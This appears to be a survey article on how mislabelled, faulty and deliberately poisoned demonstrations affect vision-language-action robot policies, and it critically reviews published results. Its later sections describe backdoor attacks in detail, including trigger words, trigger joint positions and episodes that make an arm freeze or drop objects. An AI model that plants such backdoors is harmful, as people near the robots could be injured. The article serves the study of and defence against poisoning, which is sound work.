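# Poisoned demonstrations, mislabelled trajectories and dataset provenance in the training of vision-language-action robot models

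## What is a robot policy trained on, and where can the data go wrong?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes camera images, a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" and usually the current positions of the robot's joints, and it outputs movements for the robot to carry out. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also requires that a VLA model build on at least one existing large vision or language model. The existing model provides a working knowledge of words and objects, but much less knowledge of how to move an arm. The VLA model learns that from recordings of robots at work, most of which people made by steering the robot remotely.

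Such recordings are scarce. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *DROID* that training needs images paired with the matching actions, which are hard to scrape from the internet. Someone has to stand beside a robot and do the task repeatedly. Developers therefore pool recordings from university labs, hobbyists, companies and online crowds. A team that trains on the pool is also training on mistakes made by people it has never met, and possibly on data they corrupted on purpose.

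### Learning by copying

Robot data come in episodes. An episode is one recorded demonstration of a task: images, robot states, actions and an instruction. The states and actions, in order of time, make up its trajectory. The usual way to train on episodes is behaviour cloning, which means adjusting the network until it reproduces the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

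$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\left(A_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t},\,\ell_i,\,s_{i,t}\right)$$

Here $o_{i,t}$ stands for the camera images at moment $t$ of episode $i$, $\ell_i$ for the written instruction, $s_{i,t}$ for the joint state, and $A_{i,t}$ for what the demonstrator did next.

In most current models, $A$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the model predicts at once and the robot then executes. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) uses a small arm with two cameras and six joints, so each action in the chunk is a set of six joint positions. If the chunk is wrong, the robot makes a series of wrong movements before new images affect what it does.

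Models differ in how their training scores a match with the recording. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four widely used models. OpenVLA turns movements into discrete symbols and predicts them much as a language model predicts words. OpenVLA-OFT minimises the absolute difference between the predicted chunk and the recorded one. π0 and π0.5 learn to transform random noise into a plausible chunk, a technique called flow matching. All four score better the more closely they copy the recording. The policy is the trained network, seen as a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does.

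According to Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) in *LeRobot*, behaviour cloning is attractive because nobody has to design a reward and the robot does less risky trial and error. However, the training objective has no term for the outcome, so whatever the demonstrator did counts as correct, including a hesitation or a collision. The instruction is only one more input, and the model will fit whatever link between words and motion the data contain. This makes wrong labels harmful and backdoors possible. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a word, an object or a starting position of the robot. The model learns a trigger in the same way as any other condition that predicts certain actions very well.

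### One episode on its way to a policy

Bühler and Schutera gave their robot the task of picking up a blue brick and placing it on a black square. A demonstration of this task lasts 15 seconds. Many people may handle the recording before it is used to train a policy, and it can be corrupted at any step, by accident or on purpose. Researchers have tested some of the deliberate manipulations described below in experiments. The others are ones that whoever holds the file at that step could carry out.

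In teleoperation, the operator moves a hand controller, or a "leader" arm whose motions the robot copies. The operator may clip the edge of the table by accident and carry on. A malicious operator can also perform a different task whenever a certain object is in view, and the episode will still show smooth, real motion.

During recording, software stores the camera streams, joint readings and commands as a teleoperation log. Khazatsky and colleagues designed their protocol with ordinary mistakes in mind, such as leaving the robot out of a camera's view. Delay is harder to notice. If the images lag, each action is paired with an image from an earlier moment. Someone with access to the stored file can overwrite the actions, as Bühler and Schutera did to make their poisoned episodes.

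**Cutting.** A log can contain several attempts or subtasks, so a person or a program cuts it into clips. *GreenWAM* (2026), which describes a corpus of 1.44 million subtask clips, warns against cutting whole episodes into fixed-length windows, because this puts unrelated subtasks into one example and pairs each window with a label written for a different interval. The brick clip, for example, might open with the arm still clearing away the previous object. A saboteur could also move a cut deliberately so that dangerous motion falls under a harmless label.

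**Labelling.** For DROID, up to three crowd workers each wrote an instruction for an episode after it was recorded. In larger collections, a model does much of the labelling. *PDRVLA* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave a model roughly one frame per second, then spread its subtask labels over the frames between. The corpus has 1.79 billion frames with subtask labels, including some labelled at the source, and the model processed 4.4% of that total. An instruction-trajectory mismatch occurs when the behaviour is coherent but the description is wrong, such as a "red brick" label on a video of a blue brick. A deliberate mismatch can be as small as one extra word in the instruction, which then serves as a trigger.

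Robots differ in units, axes and conventions, so converting their data to a common format can introduce errors. Wang and colleagues convert positions to metres, point the x axis forward, and put grippers on a scale where 0 means closed and 1 means open. If a source used the opposite scale and nobody noticed, the converted episode records the gripper as opening when the operator closed it. Volunteers have also converted many datasets to LeRobot's format, and whoever uploads a converted copy can change the episodes in it.

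*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) merged 60 datasets without aligning their coordinate frames, so the same action vector can produce very different motions on different robots. The paper acknowledges this as a compromise. Merging can also lose a column of data. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) describes a public release of 600 human demonstrations and 3,118 attempts by trained policies, with a success label on each episode. If a merging script drops that label, the model learns to copy every episode, including the roughly 62% that are failures. Merging also gives outsiders a natural opportunity to plant episodes, since one dataset among hundreds may get little scrutiny.

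Developers first train a general model on the merged corpus, a stage called pre-training. They often publish the result as a checkpoint, a saved copy that others can download. If a dataset entered the corpus twice under different names, its mistakes carry double weight in training. A dishonest publisher can also build a backdoor into the checkpoint before releasing it.

**Fine-tuning.** The team that wants its robot to put the brick on the square continues training the model on episodes from that robot, perhaps only a few hundred (Bühler and Schutera used 320). In a set that small, if one operator recorded every episode, there are no other demonstrations to outweigh that operator's bad habits. An outside contractor who runs this step can alter the training procedure as well as the data.

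Routine filters catch some of these problems. Wang and colleagues reject episodes that are too short, lack usable actions, have images and states that cannot be aligned, or have a task description that conflicts with the source's metadata. These rules find malformed recordings, but an episode with sharp images, consistent units and a smooth motion towards the wrong place can pass them all. In *The Robot Data Factory*, Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the quality of the recording, which includes synchronisation, calibration and provenance (the record of where the data came from), from the quality of the physical behaviour. They say a failed attempt can be excellent data if the record captures why it failed. In plain behaviour cloning, however, the policy is trained to imitate an unlabelled failure like any other demonstration.

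### Where the episodes come from in 2026

Open X-Embodiment (O'Neill et al.) combines datasets from 34 research labs and holds over a million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot. DROID has a more uniform origin, since its 50 collectors, at 13 institutions, all used the same model of arm. They recorded 76,000 successful episodes, or 350 hours, in 564 scenes. An outsider could not have added an episode, but crowd workers recruited through a commercial labelling platform wrote the instructions. The release also includes roughly 16,000 episodes that the collectors marked as unsuccessful.

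LeRobot, the robotics library of Hugging Face, is far more open, because anyone with an account can upload datasets to the company's website. Cadene and colleagues counted more than 16,000 datasets from over 2,200 contributors in September 2025. More than half were recorded with the SO-100 and SO-101, arms that cost about €225. A typical contribution is small, and their figures for the two arms work out at about 15 episodes per dataset. In its *State of Open Source* review, Hugging Face (2026) reported 26,991 robotics datasets on its site in 2025, up from 1,145 a year earlier.

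These uploads reach general-purpose models. Bühler and Schutera cite a LeRobot community collection of 481 datasets and 22,900 episodes, and note that developers use community data to train the base models they release. Wang and colleagues included selected subsets of LeRobot community data in a corpus that also contains DROID.

A company with its own fleet decides who operates the robots, but its model may still be trained on episodes recorded by outsiders. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) reports 6,000 hours of recordings from its developers' own H1 robots, selected after cleaning. The project also took in public data: before filtering, 158,927 records from AgiBot World (which has over a million trajectories), 130,688 from ABC-130K and 123,489 from RoboMIND 2.0 (which has over 310,000).

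The amount of purchased data is the hardest to estimate, because a private sale need not leave a public record. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) illustrates crowd collection, though its videos show human hands and no robot. It contains 72,754 episodes of manual work, totalling 10,124 hours, which its curators selected from recordings that 12,227 contributors made with head-mounted cameras. A buyer of data collected this way depends on how well the vendor vets thousands of contributors.

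Synthetic data are now about as plentiful as real data. Wang and colleagues list 1.26 million real-robot trajectories (14,893 hours) and 1.22 million that people recorded with a handheld gripper, compared with 1.87 million from simulation. They made another 0.90 million from videos of human hands by computing how a robot arm would follow the same path and drawing the arm into the picture. These come from 74,813 human demonstrations, each adapted to up to twelve robot arms, so one bad demonstration can become twelve bad trajectories.

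World models, which predict future images or states, are another generator. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, trained one for surgical robots. Their dataset pools 780 hours of data from more than 50 institutions, in settings from digital simulation to live clinical procedures. Whoever supplied a world model's training recordings has some indirect influence on what it generates.

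### Honest error, data-only attacker, training-control attacker

How much a corrupted episode can do depends on who made it and what else that person controls.

Honest errors can damage training data, but they aren't designed to stay hidden until a trigger appears. If an operator accidentally clips the table during a demonstration, the resulting fault therefore has a fair chance of showing up in ordinary testing.

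A data-only attacker can contribute episodes but does not control the training. Bühler and Schutera study this case by adding one or three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones and then training as usual. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of all training episodes, so adding three to 320 gives a rate of 0.93%. The attacker in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) also changes only the demonstrations, not the model's architecture or operation, but alters 20% of them. A single supplier could conceivably poison that share of a small fine-tuning set, but in a merged corpus of a million trajectories it would amount to 200,000, which is hard to imagine from any one uploader.

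A training-control attacker trains or modifies the model and then passes it on. Huang and colleagues study an attacker of this kind, who poisons only 1% of the demonstrations but has full access to the model and adjusts the trigger to suit it. The attacker also has the clean and poisoned episodes update separate sets of weights, then fuses the weights into one normal-looking policy. Someone who only uploads episodes might be able to poison 1% of a dataset, but would not have this control over the model and its training. The experiment is therefore evidence about the danger of downloading a finished model, and much weaker evidence about what 1% of poison in a public dataset would do.

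### LIBERO and the two success rates

Many of the experiments run on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Its four commonly used suites have ten tasks each. *LIBERO* (2023) explains that every task in the Spatial suite is to put a bowl on a plate, but the spatial relation the robot has to recognise changes. The Object suite changes the object to pick up. The Goal suite keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes only the goal, such as turning on the stove or putting the wine bottle on the rack. Tasks in the Long suite require several actions in sequence. Labelling errors are a particular concern in the Goal suite because the scene looks the same in every task, so the policy can identify the task only from the instruction.

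The datasets are small. Each task has 50 successful expert demonstrations, according to *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025), which makes 500 per suite. A 1% poisoning rate is therefore about five episodes per suite.

Attack studies report two success rates. The clean success rate is how often the policy completes the instructed task when no trigger is present. The target success rate is how often a triggered policy completes the attacker's chosen task. For OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite, Huang and colleagues list 97.6% clean success and 0% target success for an unpoisoned model, and 95.2% and 86.4% for their attacked model. A buyer who tests without the trigger would see a loss of 2.4 points. That gap is uncertain because the unpoisoned figure comes from a published evaluation whose protocol may differ.

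Clean scores on LIBERO are now close to 100%. Huang and colleagues report unpoisoned averages of 76.5% for the older OpenVLA and between 94% and 97% for the other three models, and Wang and colleagues report 99.3% for theirs. A high clean score therefore doesn't distinguish a sound model from a well-made backdoored one.

Some attacks are meant only to stop the robot, so there is no target task to complete. The measure is how far ordinary success falls when the trigger appears. This drop should be compared with that of an unpoisoned model given the same trigger, because the trigger alone can lower success. Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned policy placed the brick about half the time, but only 27.8% of the time when the instruction contained a strange word.

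Neither rate measures how the robot completed the task. In Bühler and Schutera's test, a run earns one point if the brick ends up in the square within 30 seconds and none otherwise, so a run could earn the point even if the arm hit the bench on the way.

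## How do honest recording mistakes become unsafe behaviour?

Behaviour cloning copies mistakes in the demonstrations, and their effect depends on which part of the episode is wrong. A wrong instruction pairs a good motion with the wrong words, while a clumsy or failed demonstration supplies a bad motion. A timing or conversion fault pairs a good motion with the wrong image or changes what the motion's recorded values mean. Most experiments on these faults report only how often the robot finished its task, which is weak evidence about whether it would have hurt someone nearby.

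### Wrong and empty instructions

Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, trained a small VLA model on LeRobot community datasets. Some instructions in these datasets were placeholders such as "task desc", some were as vague as "Hold" or "Up", and others were missing entirely. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, found the labels "lerobot_test" and "Test run" in the same kind of data. Such labels do not identify the task, so the policy learns to choose its actions from the images alone. This does little harm when the scene allows only one task, but with two cups on the table, the policy learns to pick up whichever cup the demonstrators favoured, regardless of which one the user asks for.

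A label that names the wrong task can do more damage. Consider a hypothetical set of 100 episodes, all labelled "open the drawer", of which 30 actually show someone closing it. Suppose the drawer starts half open every time, so the images give no clue to the task. Write the action as a single number, +1 for a full pull and −1 for a full push. A policy that outputs one number $a$ and trains on squared error minimises

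$$0.7\,(a-1)^2+0.3\,(a+1)^2$$

The derivative is $2(a-0.4)$, so the best output is the average, $0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$. The robot gives a weak pull that no demonstrator made, and the drawer may not move.

Other training objectives lead to different behaviour from the same 100 episodes. OpenVLA-OFT minimises the absolute difference between predicted and recorded actions, which here averages $1-0.4a$ for any predicted action $a$ between −1 and 1. This is smallest at $a=1$, so the policy pulls fully, and the bad labels have no effect until they outnumber the good ones. A flow-matching policy such as π0 learns the whole distribution of actions, so it closes the drawer about 30% of the time, as firmly as the demonstrators did. A success score counts the weak pull and the firm push equally as failures, but only the push could trap the fingers of someone who has asked for the drawer to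 open and has a hand in it.

The policy also predicts a new action chunk every second or so, and may switch between opening and closing partway through. *CAST* (2025) describes similar behaviour in a standard VLA model that had to put an object either in a pot or on a cloth. When both were in view, the model often oscillated between them.

In practice, a policy can often tell from the images which task to do. A demonstration of closing a drawer has to start with the drawer open, so a policy can learn to close open drawers and open closed ones without using the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained with the instruction hidden succeeded in 44.6% of runs across 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for a model that received the instruction. On a benchmark like that, wrong labels could ruin a policy's response to language and barely change its score.

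Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, tested the effect of mislabelling by giving 30% of LIBERO episodes the label of another task. On the Goal suite, where every task shares one scene, policies trained on the corrupted data succeeded in 58.7% of runs. After the team found and removed suspect episodes, success rose to 77.5%. On the Object suite, the corrupted data did no visible harm: success was 86.2% before cleaning and 83.2% after.

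The Object result looks much worse under a different test. Holk and colleagues left each scene unchanged but asked for a different object, such as the milk in the scene that normally goes with the alphabet soup. The policy trained on corrupted labels grasped the object it associated with the scene in 40.3% of runs and the requested object in only 28.3%. Cleaning changed these figures to 14.3% and 41.4%. Wrong-object grasps are a better indication of physical danger than a low success rate, since the object could be a knife or a bottle of solvent, but they still don't measure harm. The experiment also tested only a 30% error rate, so it doesn't show how much damage a 2% rate would do.

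A model can also learn too little from accurate labels if they repeat. Fang and colleagues point to one dataset with 104 distinct instructions for 39,350 episodes. *FineVLA* (2026) gives the same totals, identifies the dataset as BC-Z and lists 104 tasks. The repetition therefore isn't an error, since each task was recorded about 378 times on average. A policy trained on this dataset needs the instruction only to tell the 104 tasks apart. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) hypothesises that this is why current models respond poorly to instructions about how to do a task. If so, telling such a robot to move slowly or keep clear of the glass may have little effect.

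### Failed, hesitant and rough demonstrations

A failed attempt stored as a success usually contains much correct behaviour. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated dataset of 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a drink can in the correct bin. The arm reaches for the can in the same way in both groups, and the attempts diverge afterwards. A policy trained on all 200 would therefore learn to reach normally, then face the drawer problem with successes and failures split 50:50. The danger depends on how the failures end. If the operator drops the object, the episode teaches the policy to let go in mid-air, which is more dangerous with a pan of hot water than with a can.

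When an operator pauses to think, the images barely change and the recorded action is "stay still". The policy learns to stay still in that situation, and because staying still leaves the scene unchanged, it may get stuck. If the operator handles the robot roughly, the recording also contains overshoots and sudden corrections, which the policy learns as part of the task.

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, studied both problems with five older adults at a retirement facility. After 30 minutes of practice, each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave with a robot arm. The team fine-tuned π0.5 separately for each person and ran each policy 20 times. The average success rate was 15%, and one participant's policy never opened the door. When the team dropped the 40% of demonstrations with the most oscillation,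 the average rose to 38%.

Their simulated experiments show an even larger gap between groups of operators. Policies that worked from camera images placed a can correctly in 97% of runs after training on a standard set from six people of mixed skill, but in only 5% after training on a set from 15 non-experts. The non-experts' recordings were also longer and more varied, so roughness may not explain the whole difference. In both settings the team measured task success but not collisions or force, so a recorded failure to open a microwave could mean either that the robot stopped harmlessly in front of it or that it drove the gripper into the door.

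### Demonstrations that succeed unsafely

Checking whether the task succeeded does not catch an operator's dangerous shortcuts. For example, an operator might pass a cup the quickest way, by swinging the robot's arm close to the recipient's face. If the cup arrives, the episode counts as a success, and the policy learns the swing along with the rest of the motion.

*MobileH2R* (2025), which trained a robot to take objects from a person's hand using program-generated demonstrations, is one of the few papers to measure contact with people. When the program planned paths without regard to future obstacles, the trained policy touched the person in 16.1% of runs instead of 10.9%, an increase of about half. The average success rate fell by only 4 points, so someone who looked only at success would have seen a modest decline. Without a constraint on the robot's final pose, contact reached 19.8%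 and success fell by 8 points. These shortcuts came from a planner, but behaviour cloning would copy a human operator's shortcut in the same way.

Excessive force is harder to see in a recording, and operators often can't feel it. For *Force-Modulated Dexterity*, Yuan, Held and colleagues (2026) recorded people operating a robot hand remotely while the robot followed their commands stiffly. When they picked up playing cards, 90.9% of attempts succeeded, but the force exceeded the task's limit in 13.0% of frames. When they turned a nut on a bolt, it exceeded the limit in 27.4% of frames. The card limit was 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object, so exceeding it could damage a card without endangering a person. The team trained policies on 50 demonstrations per task but scored them on lifting the card or on turns completed, so it is unknown whether the policies pressed as hard as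 their demonstrators.

More dangerous motion can begin in the same way. *FACTR* (2025) describes teleoperation with a leader arm that gives no force feedback. When the robot's arm meets an object and stops, the operator keeps pushing the leader arm, and the gap between commanded and actual position grows. If contact then breaks, the controller closes the gap with a sudden movement that exceeds the joints' speed limits. An episode recorded this way contains commands to positions well beyond the object's surface, and a policy that copies them could produce the same jerk when running autonomously. FACTR observed the jerks during teleoperation, so the claim about a policy is an inference from the mechanism.

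Force feedback seems to improve the data. In *ACE-F* (2025), policies trained on demonstrations collected with force feedback did better in every task compared than policies trained on demonstrations collected without it. Again, the comparison concerns task performance. For one simulated task, the paper suggests that operators' actions were more consistent with force feedback, which would make them easier to copy whether or not they were gentler.

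### Mistimed streams and misread numbers

Timing faults in a recording shift when the robot acts. Suppose the images lag 100 milliseconds behind the actions while the arm descends at 20 centimetres per second. The image paired with "close the gripper" then shows the gripper 2 centimetres above the point where the operator closed it, so the policy learns to close too early. If the actions lag instead, the policy learns to stop too late, and the arm continues 2 centimetres into the object or the table. A constant camera delay does little harm if the deployed robot has the same delay, because the learned pairing of images and actions still holds. The delay becomes a problem when it varies between episodes or disappears after deployment.

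The closest measurement of the effect of a faulty clock comes from *DexRoam* (2026), which trains robots on recordings of people doing the task themselves. People and robots work at different speeds, so the method resamples the recordings until both reach each stage of the task together. Without this step, average success fell from 68.3% to 44.2%. The experiment deliberately left a difference in pace uncorrected rather than testing a faulty clock, but it suggests that timing mismatches alone can substantially lower a policy's success rate.

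Conversion faults can change the movement that a recorded number represents. For example, an action that begins with 0.30 can mean "go to the point 30 centimetres in front of the base" under one convention and "move 30 centimetres forward from where you are" under another. Fang and colleagues trained on data with both kinds of control, and they guard against confusion by labelling each example with the kind it uses in a short text. If a converter applies the wrong convention to one dataset among many, the policy learns conflicting actions for the same situation and may occasionally lunge. The policy itself has no check against such a movement, though speed and workspace limits in the robot's controller may stop it.

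When a whole dataset uses the wrong convention, the failure is at least obvious. DexRoam normally expresses actions relative to the robot. When its developers substituted absolute positions derived from human poses, success fell to 0% on both tasks. Few teams would deploy a robot that fails every test, but a fault in a small part of the data is more likely to go undetected in testing.

People converting logs into training data can also choose the wrong column. A teleoperation log may hold both the position the operator commanded and the position the arm reached. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives the example of a stiff microwave button. To press it, the operator has to command a position behind the button's surface, but the arm stops at the surface. A policy that copies the position reached will touch the button without pressing it. Yuan and colleagues found that a less obvious choice could do as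 much harm. Their controller softened the operator's commands whenever the force grew too high, and they stored both the original and softened commands. A policy trained on the original commands lifted no cards in 18 trials, even with the softening switched on during the test. The policy trained on the softened commands had the highest lift success in the comparison.

Camera names cause a similar mix-up. Shukor and colleagues found that an image stream called "laptop" could be a view from above, the side or the wrist, depending on the dataset. They renamed the streams by hand because the inconsistency had hurt pre-training.

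### Why small errors grow

Each fault described so far makes the policy slightly worse at choosing its next action. On a robot, these errors accumulate because each action affects what the cameras see next.

If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of any path the demonstrators took, the network still outputs an action, but no recording shows what to do from there. That action may push the gripper further left, into a situation even less like the training data. Skilled demonstrators make this worse in one respect, because they rarely drift and so rarely record how to recover.

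A standard argument in imitation learning puts a bound on the damage. Let a task take $T$ decisions, and let the policy make a serious mistake at each one with probability $\varepsilon$. Assume the worst, that it never recovers. A mistake at decision $t$ then spoils that decision and all the later ones, so the expected number of spoiled decisions is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

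If a policy makes one decision per second, with a 1% chance of a mistake each time, it loses at most 1.2 decisions on average in a 15-second task and 4.65 in a 30-second task. The limit almost quadruples when the task length doubles. If the policy could always recover within $k$ decisions, the limit would only double, because it would be about $\varepsilon kT$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a mistake and $T$ is the number of decisions in the task.

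Recording mistakes therefore raise $\varepsilon$ and can corrupt the examples from which a policy might learn to recover. But cleaning the data can remove too much, because an imperfect episode may contain the only recording of someone correcting a slip. Sojib and colleagues note that non-expert data can teach recovery and cover more situations, while trajectories that stray too far can lead the policy into states it cannot escape. When Fang and colleagues collected their own two-armed demonstrations, they limited the number of failed retries and the length of pauses without banning either.

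Compounding also makes faults hard to spot in a quick check. In DexRoam's test with absolute positions, the first predicted chunk still looked plausible because the robot's starting position resembled the training data, but the policy failed every time. Using new images more often helps somewhat. The policy in *ZERITH V2.5* predicts 16 steps but executes only four before using new images, which reduces how far the arm can move on an outdated plan. But new images don't help if the policy has never learned what to do in the situation they show.

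### How common are the faults?

Developers describe bad labels more often than they count them. Shukor and colleagues report "substantial noise" in the instructions in community datasets but give no percentage. Fang and colleagues kept 1,222 LeRobot datasets from 377 users after filtering. They describe placeholder labels as frequent but also give no rate.

They are similarly imprecise about the two best-known research collections. They say a "substantial fraction" of DROID episodes contain idle stretches, failed attempts or repetitive instructions, and that the datasets within Open X-Embodiment vary widely in control conventions and in the accuracy of their language. Their cleaned version of DROID has 74,604 episodes, close to the roughly 75,000 marked successful in the release they started from. The filter cut idle stretches out of episodes and kept the rest, so the similar count doesn't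 mean the originals were nearly faultless. Nobody seems to have published an independent count of wrong instructions in either collection.

Unsafe contact is even harder to count after the fact. Ud Din, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation*, reviewed 26 datasets and found a lack of datasets combining very complex tasks with a full range of sensor data. If a recording has no force or torque signals, a reviewer can see that the gripper closed on a cup but usually can't tell how hard it squeezed. The force figures from Yuan and colleagues cover only one laboratory's robot hand on a few tasks, and no comparable figures seem to exist for the large public collections.

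## What can poisoned demonstrations teach a robot to do?

An attacker who poisons demonstrations can make a robot stop, fail at its task, drift off target or carry out a different task. Researchers have shown all four, mostly in simulation, although at least three teams have also used physical robot arms.

### Why a few episodes can be enough

In the drawer example, 30 mislabelled episodes competed with 70 correct ones over what the robot should do in the same situation. A backdoor avoids this competition. Suppose all 100 drawer episodes are correct, and an attacker adds one more, in which the instruction contains an extra word and the arm pushes the drawer shut. Let $u$ be the policy's action without the word, and $v$ the change in its action when the word is present. Training on squared error then minimises

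$$100\,(u-1)^2+(u+v+1)^2$$

Both terms reach zero at $u=1$ and $v=-2$, so the policy pulls fully without the word and pushes fully with it. The solution would be the same with 10,000 clean episodes, because none of them contains the word.

The best action when the word is present changes if correct episodes contain the word too. If one correct "open the drawer" episode includes it, the best action is 0, halfway between the two demonstrations. If nine do, it is 0.8, almost a normal pull.

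An effective trigger is one that is absent from the clean data, and it need not look suspicious. In *AttackVLA*, a comparison of attacks on VLA models, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the word "carefully" as a trigger in one test. A user might well say that to a robot without knowing it was a trigger.

Real networks depart from this calculation because they have no separate parameter for the trigger. They have to learn to recognise it and to respond to it in scenes where they have never seen it. In *SilentDrift*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) planted one poisoned episode in each task of a simulated benchmark. When they halved the number, some tasks had no poisoned episode and the attack became much less successful, so what the policy learned in one task did not fully carry over to the others. Li and colleagues found that prolonged training could strengthen a backdoor at first and then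 weaken it. They suspect that the policy comes to rely more heavily on the clean data.

Poisoned episodes are also easier to learn from when they are consistent with each other. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared poisoned episodes containing random motion with episodes whose motion they had altered in one systematic way. Across five tasks, the random version made the robot fail in 68–76% of triggered runs, and the systematic version in 89–92%. Random motion also damaged the policy's normal performance. This may explain why honest mistakes usually make a policy worse in general instead of creating a backdoor, because they vary and don't all coincide with one rare cue. An operator who fumbled every time a particular mug was on the table could still accidentally create something like a backdoor.

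### Stopping the robot

Bühler and Schutera's attack disables a robot arm when the instruction contains an invented word. An operator who knew the hardware recorded 400 clean episodes of the brick task on an SO-101 arm, and the team held back 80 of them for testing. They made each poisoned episode from a clean one by adding the invented word to its instruction and replacing the recorded movement with a single fixed arm position.

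Bühler and Schutera first trained smolVLA on the clean data. They then continued training three copies, one on clean data alone, one with a single poisoned episode added and one with three. Each copy attempted the task 120 times on the real arm. In 30 of those attempts the instruction was normal, and in the other 90 it contained the word at the front, in the middle or at the end. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

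| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% (25 of 90) |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% (6 of 90) |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% (0 of 90) |

After training with three poisoned episodes, the arm moved to the fixed position and stayed there no matter where the word appeared in the instruction, although the word always came first in the poisoned episodes. The policy had evidently linked the behaviour to the word itself and not just to the opening of the sentence.

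The paper's text compares the 6.7% result from one poisoned episode with the 50% that the same policy achieved on normal instructions, a drop of about 43 points. But the word alone reduced the unpoisoned policy to 27.8%, presumably because smolVLA handles unfamiliar instructions badly, so the poisoned episode accounts for a drop of about 21 points. That is still large, and with 90 trials on each side, luck in the trials alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the team trained only one policy for each condition, so nobody knows how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

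A single poisoned episode also seems to have taught the policy something other than stopping. The team compared the policy's predicted movements with the 80 held-out recordings, on a scale where 1 was the best match among all conditions and 0 the worst. With the word present, the policy trained on one poisoned episode still scored 0.94, the same as on normal instructions, while the policy trained on three scored 0.17. On the real arm, the first policy moved towards the brick, but too inaccurately to finish the task. It may have learned a weak version of the backdoor or become less reliable whenever an instruction looked odd. Testing it with a different invented word would help show which, but the team tried only one word.

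The claim that normal performance didn't suffer is also imprecise. Each policy had only 30 trials with normal instructions, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points either way at a success rate near 50%. The trials rule out a very large drop, but a loss of ten points could have gone unnoticed. The low starting rate also makes such a loss easier to miss in practice. Bühler and Schutera attribute the low rate to the random placement of the brick, the 30-second limit, modest computing power and noise from moving parts.

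Even so, the experiment is good evidence that an attacker with access only to the training data can disable a policy trained on a small dataset. It is an open question whether three episodes would be enough in a dataset a hundred times larger.

How dangerous it is for a robot to stop depends on what it is doing. An arm that freezes over a table only fails to finish its task, but one that freezes while carrying something heavy or helping a person stand up could hurt someone. The attack also leaves the motors on and sends the arm to a position unrelated to the task, and the arm could hit something on the way.

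### Making the task fail

Other attacks leave the robot moving but prevent it from finishing its task. TabVLA, which seems to have been renamed DropVLA later, makes the gripper open when a trigger appears. Li and colleagues tested it on three VLA models in simulation, with a poisoning rate of 4%, and measured average attack success of 88% with a visual trigger and 95% with a word. On a physical Franka arm, a seven-joint research robot, attack success was 20%. Photographs of the physical test show the arm dropping a piece of fried chicken halfway to its destination.

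It is unclear exactly what the 20% measures, because the paper defines success for this attack as the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout, which does not describe an arm that carries food and drops it. The simulated figures have the same ambiguity, so although they show that the trigger strongly affects the policy, they are not a reliable count of dropped objects.

*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack that makes a robot fail its task without directing it to do anything specific instead. When Li and colleagues tested it in simulation, triggered policies failed in about 98–100% of runs on average. That figure includes failures that would have happened without the attack. In a related test, backdoored versions of SpatialVLA, one of the three models, completed only 14–23% of tasks in the Long suite even without a trigger. A model that weak would score around 80% on the same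 measure with no attack. The attacker must also control the training procedure, so the risk comes mainly from downloaded models.

Guo and colleagues' attack changes only the data. Its trigger is the position of the robot's joints when the task begins. Using a physical SO-101 arm, the team recorded 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks, including opening a drawer, pressing a button and inserting a peg, and poisoned 10% of the demonstrations. They then trained three VLA models (SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA) and two smaller imitation policies.

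When the arm started from the trigger position, it failed in 89.5–98.3% of trials, depending on the task and the policy. From its normal position, its success rate was at most 3.7 points lower than an unpoisoned policy's. These are some of the strongest results on a physical robot, but the paper's results tables don't show how often an unpoisoned policy fails from the trigger position. A policy that has always started from one place may struggle when it starts from another, just as smolVLA struggled with an unfamiliar word, so it is unclear how much of the failure rate the backdoor caused.

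The attack success rate is also hard to interpret in the team's simulated results. On LIBERO's Long suite, the backdoored version of ACT, one of the smaller policies, completed 48.3% of normal runs and failed the other 51.7%, yet its reported attack success rate was 45.7%. If that were simply the failure rate with the trigger, the trigger would have made the robot slightly more reliable. The team may have excluded some failures from the count, but it's unclear from the paper's definition which ones.

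The same study also tested *BadVLA* and an older attack, TrojanRobot, on the physical arm. BadVLA made the robot fail in 54–76% of triggered trials and TrojanRobot in 36–71%. Guo and colleagues attribute these lower figures to the visual triggers, since an object looks different on camera when the light, viewpoint or background changes. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison comes from the developers of a competing attack.

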